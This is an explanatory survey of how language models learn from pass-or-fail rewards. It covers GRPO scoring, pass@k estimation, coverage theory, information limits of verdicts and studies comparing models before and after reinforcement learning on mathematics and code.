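# Limits of self-improvement in language models trained on sparse feedback

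## How a model learns from its own attempts

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict a vast body of existing text. They can then train it further on text the model itself produced.

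Self-improvement here means that a model gets better at some class of tasks by using its own work. The feedback on that work is often sparse. An answer thousands of words long may receive only a single pass-or-fail grade. Researchers disagree about whether this feedback can teach a model anything new or only brings out what it could already do.

### The training loop

The model receives a problem and writes several attempts, each a complete answer. A checker, which is a program or rule, scores each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to write the attempts that scored 1. The adjusted model makes the next round of attempts, and the cycle repeats. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as a redistribution of probability among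 the texts a model might write.

For mathematics, a checker typically compares the final answer with a stored one. For programming, it runs the code against a set of tests. Neither method evaluates the reasoning, so an attempt that reaches the right number through faulty algebra earns a 1, while one that goes wrong only in its last line earns a 0. Checkers also sometimes misjudge the answer itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models them as noisy channels that reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, at two separate error rates.

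Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early version of the loop in *STaR*. They had a model write out its reasoning on a large set of questions, kept only the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process. Failed attempts gave no training signal, so improvement ended when the model stopped solving new training problems. For problems the model failed, they therefore supplied the correct answer as a hint and trained on the reasoning it then produced.

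The current form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named and described as a simplified relative of STaR. The paper's training objective is a reward, fixed for a correct answer and zero otherwise, minus a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift from those it had before this training began. The penalty matters because training can increase reward at the expense of the model's other abilities. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, more drift usually went with lower average scores across other tests.

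The loop's gains vary widely. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied it directly to a model from the company DeepSeek, without first training the model on human-written solutions. They drew 16 attempts at each question, used 32 questions per update and ran 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. They gave equal weight to rewards for a correct final answer and for keeping the reasoning inside designated tags. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The gains in *Tulu 3* were far smaller. On grade-school word problems, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while a 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%, probably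 because it had little room left to improve.

### Scoring attempts against one another

Most current RLVR systems use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). GRPO scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

score = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

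Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 pass. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each pass scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure scores (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. GRPO then raises the probability of the tokens in the two passing attempts and lowers it for the tokens in the other six, in proportion to the scores. A cap limits how much any one update can change these probabilities. GRPO therefore learns from failures, which STaR discarded, but only when at least one attempt at the problem passes.

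Other splits of the 8 attempts give different scores:

| Attempts that pass | Score of each pass | Score of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all 8 attempts fail, the mean reward is zero and every attempt's reward equals it, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens when all 8 pass, but that hardly matters. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) name this collapse as one of the method's main weaknesses in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail all 8 about 92% of the time, which is the simplest reason low success rates stall learning.

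The exact numbers depend on how the group's standard deviation is computed, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that there is more than one way. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 inside the formula would turn +1.73 into +1.62. Whether to divide by the standard deviation at all matters more. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all attempts get the same verdict. Some versions of GRPO therefore drop it. Without the division, a lone success on a very hard problem counts for less (0.875 instead of 2.65 in the example), even though it may be exactly what one would want the model to learn from.

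All the tokens in an attempt share one score. If a failed attempt contains nine sound steps and one mistake, the update makes all ten less likely. Training separates sound steps from mistakes only over many attempts, as sound steps appear more often in attempts that pass than in those that fail.

### Worked examples and self-written procedures

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on texts that someone supplies, which here are worked examples, meaning full correct solutions. For each token of a solution, the algorithm raises the probability that the model would write that token after the ones before it. A 500-token solution therefore provides 500 targets, whereas a checker's verdict on an attempt of the same length provides one bit. The solution can also be one that the model would never have produced on its own.

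Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs examples written by people or generated by a stronger model, and none exist for problems that nobody has solved. According to Hübotter and colleagues, SFT has a rich signal but needs a strong teacher and trains the model on text it did not write, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on its own attempts and needs only a checker, but has a weak signal. Guo and colleagues had another reason for leaving out SFT. They hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones.

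The methods overlap more than their names suggest. STaR updates the weights exactly as SFT does, and differs only in that the model writes the solutions, which are then selected by a check on the final answer. When worked examples beat pass-or-fail reward in a comparison, the advantage may come from the denser signal or from content in the examples that the model could not have written.

A model can also change its behaviour without training. It writes down instructions or lessons, sometimes as a "skill file", and software places that text in the prompt for a later task. The weights stay fixed, but the text can still change what the model does because the probability of each token depends on everything before it. Hübotter and colleagues use the same effect in their training method. They show a model the error message that its program produced, and the model, with its weights unchanged, assigns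 new probabilities to the tokens of its failed attempt. Deleting a self-written procedure completely removes its influence, whereas undoing a weight update requires a saved copy of the old weights.

### Counting successes over many attempts

Accuracy per attempt on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A different measure is needed to determine whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more tries.

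Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% success rate per attempt therefore has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.99^100, or about a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts.

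Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used the measure to test Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote Python programs. On 164 hand-written problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. Its success rate varied widely between problems. On three that the paper prints, single attempts passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The last would take 200 attempts on average to solve once, and its pass@100 is about 39%.

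In practice nobody knows p, so researchers draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the c that are correct. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k for each problem as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. They then average over problems. A more obvious method would put the observed success rate c/n into the earlier formula, but that gives an answer that is too low on average. Take 200 attempts with 2 successes. The obvious method gives a pass@100 of 63%, and the formula of Chen and colleagues gives 75%. The higher figure may look wrong for a model whose true rate is 1%. But another run of 200 attempts by the same model could easily contain one success, or none, and the estimate would then be 50% or zero. Over many such runs the estimates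 average out to the correct 63%.

Pass@k is a limited measure of usefulness because someone still has to pick out the correct attempt. When a version of Codex with extra training made a hundred attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of problems, but choosing the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability solved only 44.5%. The score also depends on the sampling settings. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best setting for pass@100 allowed much more randomness than the best one for pass@1.

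Pass@k uses a model's sampled answers to estimate its coverage, which is how much probability it already gives to correct answers, and so how many attempts it needs to find one. Sharpening is training that moves probability towards good answers the model could already produce. If sharpening raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 60%, pass@1 becomes sixty times as high, but pass@1000 can barely rise because it was already above 99.9%.

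### Three meanings of "already knows"

Much of the dispute about RLVR is over the claim that it only strengthens what a model already knows. People do not always mean the same thing by this claim.

Sometimes they mean that the starting model can produce the whole answer, if only occasionally. Pass@k tests for this. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sense, counting a problem as within a model's scope if any of k attempts solves it. Yue, Chen and colleagues caution that on mathematics problems, some successes in a large sample will be lucky guesses with bad reasoning behind them. They also note that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually spell out a proof, so the claim is meaningful only for numbers of attempts that someone could really make.

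A weaker meaning is that the model can perform each step on its own, though it may never put them together. If a solution has five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, independently, the whole solution appears in about 0.24% of attempts. With ten such steps, it appears in about 6 attempts per million. Sampling would suggest that the model lacks the ability, and training with a pass-or-fail reward would almost never have a success to reinforce. Partial credit, which is reward for getting part of a task right, can change this. Clay and colleagues gave a model credit for intermediate results on a single AIME problem, and it learned to combine partial steps into complete solutions that it had rarely produced before. Whether that counts as new knowledge depends partly on the definition, since the complete solutions were nearly new but the individual steps were not.

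The word can also refer to facts that the model has stored in its weights but does not recall when asked. Recalling them may not require any reasoning. The model answers a direct question wrongly, but answers correctly when the question is reworded or after some preliminary text. Clay and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yang and others whose title includes the claim that reinforcement learning "unlocks parametric knowledge", meaning knowledge in the weights. Better retrieval of this kind could look like learning a new fact.

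### The questions and the evidence

The main question is whether, and in which of these senses, training on pass-or-fail reward can take a model beyond what it already represents. A more practical question is how such reward compares with worked examples when the material is new to the model. The last question is when models whose weights stay fixed become less accurate by using procedures they wrote for themselves.

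No single kind of study settles any of these questions. Theory can derive how the number of attempts needed grows as coverage shrinks, but only under assumptions that real training may break. Researchers can sample real models repeatedly before and after training, though a model that fails in 1,000 attempts might still succeed in 100,000. Controlled training experiments let researchers decide what the starting model can do, but usually involve small models and artificial tasks. Direct comparisons vary the kind of feedback on the same problems, so they are the natural way to test reward against worked examples, as long as both get a fair share of data and computing. Tests of deployed systems come closest to actual use, but outsiders seldom know what the system was trained on, so it is hard for them to be sure that a task was new to it.

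## What theory says about learning from pass-or-fail rewards

The *Tulu 3* training objective rewards correct answers and penalizes the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. If training optimized this objective perfectly, a short calculation would predict the result. Much of the debate over whether reward only strengthens abilities a model already has stems from this calculation.

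### The ideal result of training

Let a(y) be the probability that the starting model writes the answer y to some problem, and let q(y) be the probability after training. The reward r(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The objective is

J(q) = (average of r(y) under q) − β × KL(q, a)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q(y)/a(y)) over answers drawn from q. It is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities separate. The constant β sets the price of drift. The best possible q is

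q\*(y) = a(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, compare any candidate q with q\*. Since log(q/q\*) = log(q/a) − r/β + log Z, averaging over answers drawn from q gives KL(q, q\*) = log Z − J(q)/β, or

J(q) = β × (log Z − KL(q, q\*))

Z is the same for every candidate, and KL divergence is never negative. J is therefore highest when KL(q, q\*) is zero, which happens only when q equals q\*.

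This derivation is standard, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works out the pass-or-fail case. The weight of every correct answer is multiplied by exp(1/β) and the weight of every wrong answer stays the same, so training multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). With 1/β = 5, the multiplier is about 148. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has odds of 1 to 99, which become 148 to 99, a success rate of about 60%. A success rate of one in a million becomes about 0.015%, and a success rate of zero does not change.

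The correct answers also keep their relative probabilities. If the starting model wrote one valid proof ten times as often as another, the ideal trained model does too. This is pure sharpening, since the reward has no effect on which correct answers are more likely than others.

The zero case doesn't arise in a standard language model, which gives every token some probability, however small, and therefore gives every finite answer a probability above zero. Developers also choose β, and with 1/β = 15 instead of 5, a starting probability of one in a million becomes 77%. So the formula contains no threshold below which an ability is out of reach. It describes where perfect training would end, but not how many attempts it would take to get there.

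### Where real training departs from the ideal

The derivation assumes that training can set the probability of each answer to each problem independently. A real model uses the same weights for all problems. An update that makes it more likely to check its arithmetic on one problem will probably make it do so on others, including some that it has never solved. Its success rate on those could rise from one in a million to one in a hundred without any reward on them, and it could then succeed often enough to learn from rewards on them directly. The rate could also fall if habits that work on easy problems are wrong for hard ones. The ideal formula doesn't predict the size or direction of this transfer, so only experiments can determine them.

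Pass-or-fail rewards alone do not determine which correct answers a model keeps producing. Suppose a problem has three correct answers and training uses no penalty for moving away from the starting model, as some developers now recommend. A model that always writes the first answer gets an average reward of 1, and so does a model that produces any mixture of the three. Dymetman points out that the reward therefore does not single out one best policy (a rule for choosing answers, here the model's probabilities) from this infinite set. With a small penalty, there is one best policy. As the penalty's weight β shrinks towards zero, that policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is what one would get by sampling from the starting model and discarding every wrong answer.

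Training may favor one fully correct policy over others even without a penalty, because the model generates the attempts itself. According to a proof in *RL's Razor* (2025), training on pass-or-fail reward amounts to repeatedly filtering the current model's answers down to the correct ones and fitting the model to them. If the model belongs to an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class, and that class contains a fully correct policy, the process converges to the fully correct policy that diverges least from the starting model.

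Real networks may not meet those conditions. Dymetman illustrates the problem with an example small enough to compute exactly. The possible answers are the 27 sequences of three digits from 0 to 2, and an answer is correct if its last digit equals its first. The starting model is right about 35% of the time. The model being trained generates each digit from only the previous one, so it has no access to the first digit when it generates the last. It therefore cannot represent the filtered model, which spreads its probability over all nine correct sequences, but it can be right nearly every time by repeating the same digit. At 1/β = 5, the optimized model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the filtered model would give about 49% to the other six correct sequences. At 10 or more, the optimized model generates almost nothing but 000.

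The same restricted model could have stayed much closer to the filtered one, as Dymetman notes, but one of the closer alternatives is right only 39% of the time, so someone who wants correct answers might prefer the repetitive model. The loss matters if the abandoned answers use methods that other problems require. It is also one reason a trained model might solve fewer problems than its starting model when both get many attempts. Dymetman presents the step from this example to large networks as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, which seems right because a large network has far more freedom than a model with access to one digit.

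### Waiting for a success

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G, which is 85% for p = 1% and G = 16. The table lists this probability alongside the ideal success rate for 1/β = 5.

| Success rate before training | Ideal rate after training | Chance that all 16 attempts fail |
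|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.3% | 0.002% |
| 10% | 94.3% | 18.5% |
| 1% | 60.0% | 85.1% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 98.4% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 99.998% |

At a 1% success rate, learning is much easier than the 85% chance of an empty group suggests. About one group in seven contains a success, and each success makes the next more likely. By the time the rate reaches 5%, the chance of an empty group has fallen to 44%. At a success rate of one in a million, learning hardly starts. The DeepSeek run that Guo and colleagues reported used about 5.3 million attempts. If all of them had gone to problems this hard, the run would have found about five successes. Larger groups would not have helped, because the expected number of successes depends only on the total number of attempts.

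These figures are for a model that keeps sampling in the ordinary way until it succeeds. A better algorithm might search more efficiently, and several groups of theorists have asked by how much.

### Coverage and the cost of search

In the simplest setting, a model has no external checker and trains on its own judgement of its answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study this setting in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. Such training might work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A program can quickly compute the probability that a model assigns to a particular answer, but finding the most probable answer is, in the worst case, as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method. The model may therefore seldom write the answer it would judge best.

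Huang and colleagues define sharpening as training that moves probability towards the answers the model is most certain of. In their main theorems, certainty is the probability the model gives to the whole answer. A model counts as sharpened if, on nearly all problems, it gives most of its probability to the starting model's most likely answer. More than half is enough in practice, because choosing the most likely token at every step is then guaranteed to produce that answer.

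The cost depends on a coverage coefficient, which is the average over problems of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for the best answer. A few hard problems can dominate it. If that probability is 1% on half the problems and 0.001% on the other half, the coefficient is the average of 100 and 100,000, or 50,050. Huang and colleagues prove two results about it:

- For the worst-case class of models, any algorithm that can only sample answers and read off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to the coefficient.
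- A simple method nearly achieves this minimum. It draws many answers to each problem, keeps the one with the highest probability and trains on it by SFT. The proof assumes that the model being trained is flexible enough to reproduce the selected answers.

Neither theorem implies that the selected answer is correct. That depends on whether answers to which the model assigns high probability tend to be correct, and the evidence in the same paper is mixed. Huang and colleagues had seven models draw 50 answers to each question in six test sets and keep the most probable one. Compared with choosing the most likely token at each step, this raised accuracy in 24 of the 42 combinations of model and test set and lowered it in 18. A checker largely removes the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, but finding a good answer still takes computation.

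Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) analyse that case in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They count verdicts and sampled answers separately, which is useful because a verdict may require a slow experiment or a human expert, while a sample needs only computing time. Their coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the ideal trained model raises the probability of any answer. For a reward between 0 and 1, the penalty caps this coefficient at exp(1/β), or about 148 when 1/β = 5. Raising a success rate from one in a million to 77% gives a coefficient of about 770,000.

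They find that an algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative answers can learn from a number of verdicts that depends on the complexity of the reward and not on coverage. But for some problems, the number of samples it must draw still grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a limit that the penalty sets, unless it checks about an eighth of all possible answers. In the proof, a single hidden answer earns a high reward. The algorithm may sample from the starting model or any adjusted version of it, but only versions already tuned almost exactly to the hidden answer are likely to write it. The algorithm can either search through the possible adjustments, whose number grows exponentially with the number of adjustable features, or keep sampling the starting model until the answer turns up.

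Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that uses extra samples to reduce the number of verdicts needed. It draws many pairs of answers from the starting model and requests verdicts only when a pair differs, in its measurable features, from everything it has already checked. It uses those verdicts to estimate how reward depends on the features, then uses the estimate to choose further answers. More sampling improves the search without requiring more verdicts in this first stage. For mathematics problems with stored answers, verdicts take almost no computation, so requesting fewer of them saves little, and most of the computation still goes toward coverage.

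All of these results assume a simplified model in which training adjusts only the weights in a sum of fixed features, roughly like a language model with every layer frozen except the last. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that the later training of large models behaves similarly, but a network that learns new features could escape the lower bound or do worse than the algorithm's guarantee. The lower bound also describes the hardest problems and does not establish how common they are.

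Another theorem, on partial credit, shows that under stronger assumptions an algorithm can replace coverage of whole answers with coverage of individual tokens or steps. The assumptions include that the algorithm can return to a partial answer and try again, and that the features of a partial answer have a simple relationship to its chance of success. In the earlier example of ten steps, each with a 30% chance of success, a whole solution appears about once in 170,000 attempts. If the algorithm can recognize each correct step, it needs about 3.3 tries per step, or 33 in all. In practice, however, recognizing a promising partial answer may require much of the knowledge that the model lacks.

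### Where coverage comes from

If coverage determines how hard it is to learn from reward, it matters how a model acquires coverage. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trace it to the initial training on text. They measure it with a coverage profile, which is finer than a single coefficient. For each number N, the profile gives the share of answers drawn from a target distribution, such as the training text or an expert's solutions, that the target is at least N times as likely to produce as the model is. If the share is 5% at N = 100, the model is at most a hundredth as likely as the target to write each of those 5% of answers.

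Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for success when a method draws about N answers and a checker picks the best. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary too, and that the relationship is less well understood.

Their main theorem concerns ordinary next-token prediction. Developers usually monitor this training through the cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. The cross-entropy of whole answers can grow with their length. Coverage can improve faster because giving a training answer N times too little probability lowers the total log probability by log N, so a model that maximizes this total cannot make many such mistakes. The theorem assumes that some model in the class under training matches the data distribution exactly, and that training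 finds the model with the highest likelihood. Its bound improves with more data and does not explicitly depend on the length of the answers.

In an example adapted from their argument, an answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the data, and a training set of 1,000 examples happens not to include it. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives the answer a probability of zero, which makes the cross-entropy infinite, but the coverage shortfall is only 1 in 10,000. Coverage is a sensible measure for everyday use, but it could be the wrong one for discovery, where the rare answer may be the one that matters.

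The principle is therefore a guarantee about what the training text already covers. Chen, Huang and colleagues think good coverage on a task is unlikely unless the text includes high-reward answers with reasonable probability. Most language models have trained on so much text that it is hard to tell which tasks this excludes, so experiments that control the training data are especially useful.

### How much a verdict can teach

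Counting bits gives another view of the same difficulty. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt passes with probability p, its verdict carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at p = 50%, 0.08 bits at 1% and about 0.00002 bits at one in a million. A success on a very hard problem is highly informative when it comes (about 20 bits at one in a million), but almost every verdict is a failure that anyone would have predicted.

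Pass-or-fail feedback can convey information quickly. Twenty yes-or-no questions can identify one item among a million if each question halves the remaining possibilities. But when a model guesses whole answers, a failure usually rules out only one candidate. The feedback comes closest to halving the possibilities on problems that the model solves about half the time.

A worked example can carry far more information than a pass-or-fail reward. If the model finds each of 500 tokens about as predictable as a coin toss, the solution contains about 500 bits. Many of those bits reflect only how the writer chose between equivalent phrases or laid out the equations. SFT raises the probability of the whole solution, because the example doesn't mark which parts made it correct.

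Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) turn this contrast into a testable hypothesis in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They argue that k attempts at a problem give reward training at most k × H(p) bits of useful information. They expect this information to be easy to separate from noise, because over many attempts helpful features correlate with reward and the others average out. In SFT, the model has to absorb useful and irrelevant information together. If so, reward training should need much less of the model's capacity to store what it learns.

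To test this, they restricted the room. Their method, TinyLoRA, freezes the model's weights and trains a short list of numbers. Fixed random matrices convert those numbers into small changes throughout the network, which recombine the main directions in which its weight matrices already act. Thirteen such numbers, at 16 bits each, occupy 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters from the company Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They compared GRPO with SFT on the supplied solutions:

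| Numbers trained | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters. Training just 196 parameters of the same model with GRPO on more difficult problems gave 87% of the improvement from training all its weights, measured across six mathematics tests of varying difficulty.

The result is strong evidence that, for this model and these problems, very little had to change. Twenty-six bytes are too few to store a new body of mathematics, and Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training mainly changed the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. Their second set of experiments also supports this reading, though they do not stress it. There, using an untrained baseline taken from other researchers, the same model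 scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training, and training 13 parameters raised the score only to 91.8%. Much of the gap between 76% and 91% may therefore reflect the format of the prompt or the answer.

It is less clear how far the finding extends. Training 196 parameters gave Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a related model specialized for mathematics, only about 29% of the full improvement. Meta's Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's original training included problems similar to the test. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and their SFT runs used solutions from the dataset rather than the model's own correct attempts, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of feedback from that of the source of the text.

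The experiment also does not show that reward is better for teaching new material. SFT can take in a lot of information from each example, which is wasteful when the model already has the knowledge but useful when it does not.

### Why exploring can be harder than predicting

Worked examples give a learner more information than pass-or-fail rewards do, and they also save it from having to find good behaviour itself. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) prove in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that, under an assumption from cryptography, this can greatly reduce computing time.

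The assumption concerns a puzzle in which someone secretly chooses certain positions in a string of bits. The solver sees many random strings, each labeled by whether the number of 1s in the secret positions is odd or even, and must work out the positions. If the labels are accurate, the solver can do this by solving simple equations. Randomly flipping a fraction of the labels makes the puzzle much harder. As that fraction approaches one half, no known method solves the puzzle quickly, and Golowich and colleagues assume that none exists.

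They then build environments that hide their state behind puzzles of this kind. An agent moves among a small number of hidden states but sees only a long, complicated observation, as a robot might see a camera image but not its own coordinates. Each observation determines the state, if one knows how to decode it. In the prediction task, the learner receives observations with labels that depend on the hidden state and must predict the labels of new observations. In the exploration task, it must learn to reach every reachable state without ever seeing which state it is in.

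The proof links prediction and exploration to different versions of the puzzle. A method that solves the puzzle with a low rate of flipped labels can also do the prediction, while efficient exploration would make it possible to solve the puzzle with a high rate, which by assumption nobody can do. Golowich and colleagues conclude that exploration can take longer than prediction by a factor larger than any chosen power of the environment's size. They also show that when the agent has a reward to pursue, even a perfect tool for the prediction task is not enough to make learning efficient.

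The theorem rules out the general argument that models able to learn from examples must also be able to learn from reward about as efficiently. It is weaker evidence about any particular language model, because Golowich and colleagues designed the environments to be hard, and they note natural special cases in which exploration does reduce to prediction. When a model solves a mathematics problem, the effect of its actions is also known, since each token it writes is added to the text, and the model starts with much relevant knowledge. The theorem seems more relevant to an agent that must discover what its actions do in an unfamiliar environment.

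### Can self-improvement create information?

Huang and colleagues write that self-improvement without external feedback cannot create information that the model does not already contain. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which processing data cannot increase the information it holds about anything else. The claim does not hold for all training on a model's own attempts, although people sometimes extend it that far.

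Even in the closed setting, the claim allows more improvement than it seems to. In information theory, the logical consequences of what someone knows add no new information. By that standard, anyone who knows the number 8,633 already has its prime factors, 89 and 97, although most people would need to work them out. Someone who has worked them out and remembered them can answer at once. A model that uses computing time to find answers and then trains on them makes a similar gain, which is why Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as a computational phenomenon, not a statistical one. There is no obvious limit to how useful such gains could be, since all the theorems that follow from a set of axioms are in this sense already present in them.

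A checker can also add information in the strict sense. Suppose a lock has a four-digit code that the model has no way of knowing. If the model tries codes at random without repeating any, it opens the lock after about 5,000 attempts on average. Training on that one success could raise the probability of the right code from 1 in 10,000 to near certainty. The weights would then hold about 13.3 bits of information that they didn't hold before. The model had coverage from the start, because it could always have written the code, but it would be odd to say that it already knew the code. The ideal formula depends only on whether the model can produce an answer.

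The stored answers and tests used in RLVR work in the same way when they record facts that the model could not have derived. An environment can add much more information, because it may return an error message or the outcome of an experiment instead of a single verdict. The limit is the number of attempts needed, which would be about five billion for a ten-digit code. If the four-digit lock clicked at each correct digit, the model would need about 22 attempts instead of 5,000 to learn the same 13.3 bits.

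## Comparing models before and after training by repeated sampling

In theory, how much training a starting model needs to learn from reward depends on how often it already succeeds. Researchers can estimate this success rate by giving the model many attempts at each problem, and can test its trained version on the same problems for comparison. Yue and colleagues found that the trained models were more likely to succeed on any single attempt, but the starting models solved more problems once both had enough attempts.

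### How a more accurate model can solve fewer problems

Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times as accurate on a single attempt but falls behind the original model at 14 attempts. At large k, pass@k depends almost entirely on the problems with the lowest success rates, so it matters whether a success rate is zero or just very low. If training had cut the second problem's success rate to 0.1% instead of zero, the trained model's pass@100 would be about 55%, and with 10,000 attempts the two models would tie at nearly 100%.

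Yue and colleagues looked for this reversal in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Their main mathematics comparison used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Other researchers had trained these models with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples, and the largest comparisons used 1,024 attempts per problem.

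On all the mathematics tests, the trained models led when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Two other trained models, built to do well on the AIME, also lost their large leads at small k as k increased. The starting models overtook the trained ones on programming and visual problems too.

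All of these models were small by current standards and had public weights. The comparison requires a model's versions from before and after training, and companies seldom release the earlier versions of their most capable models, so it is unclear whether the same reversal occurs in those models.

Further tests by Yue and colleagues suggest that the trained models mostly used abilities that their starting models already had. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model had more Minerva problems with success rates near 100%, fewer with rates of 10% or 20%, and more that it never solved.

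The study also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the starting model, using perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens at each step. Under the starting model, the trained model's solutions had perplexities near the low end of the range for the starting model's own solutions. This is weaker evidence, partly because it comes from only two problems. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can hide a single very unlikely step. In a 1,000-token solution, changing one token's probability from near certainty to one in a million raises perplexity by only about 1.4%, even if that token is the crucial idea.

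Changing the training method did little to remove the reversal. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, and with each one the trained model's accuracy stayed more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. Using 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly. Making the trained model's sampling as random as the starting model's also helped slightly, which suggests that lost variety explains only part of the gap. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model left accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

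By contrast, a model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored higher than its own starting model at every number of samples. Yue and colleagues conclude that such examples can introduce new patterns of reasoning, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the stronger model's knowledge.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

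Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A random guess therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including at least one correct answer. A high pass@k on such a test may be weak evidence that a model can solve the problems.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the starting model, excluding one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Most of the successes were real, but the AIME samples are too small to rule out that luck contributed substantially.

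In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that luck accounts for the reversal. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the "chain of thought") are correct. They compared a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with its starting version, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning. The starting model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k they tested, up to 1,024.

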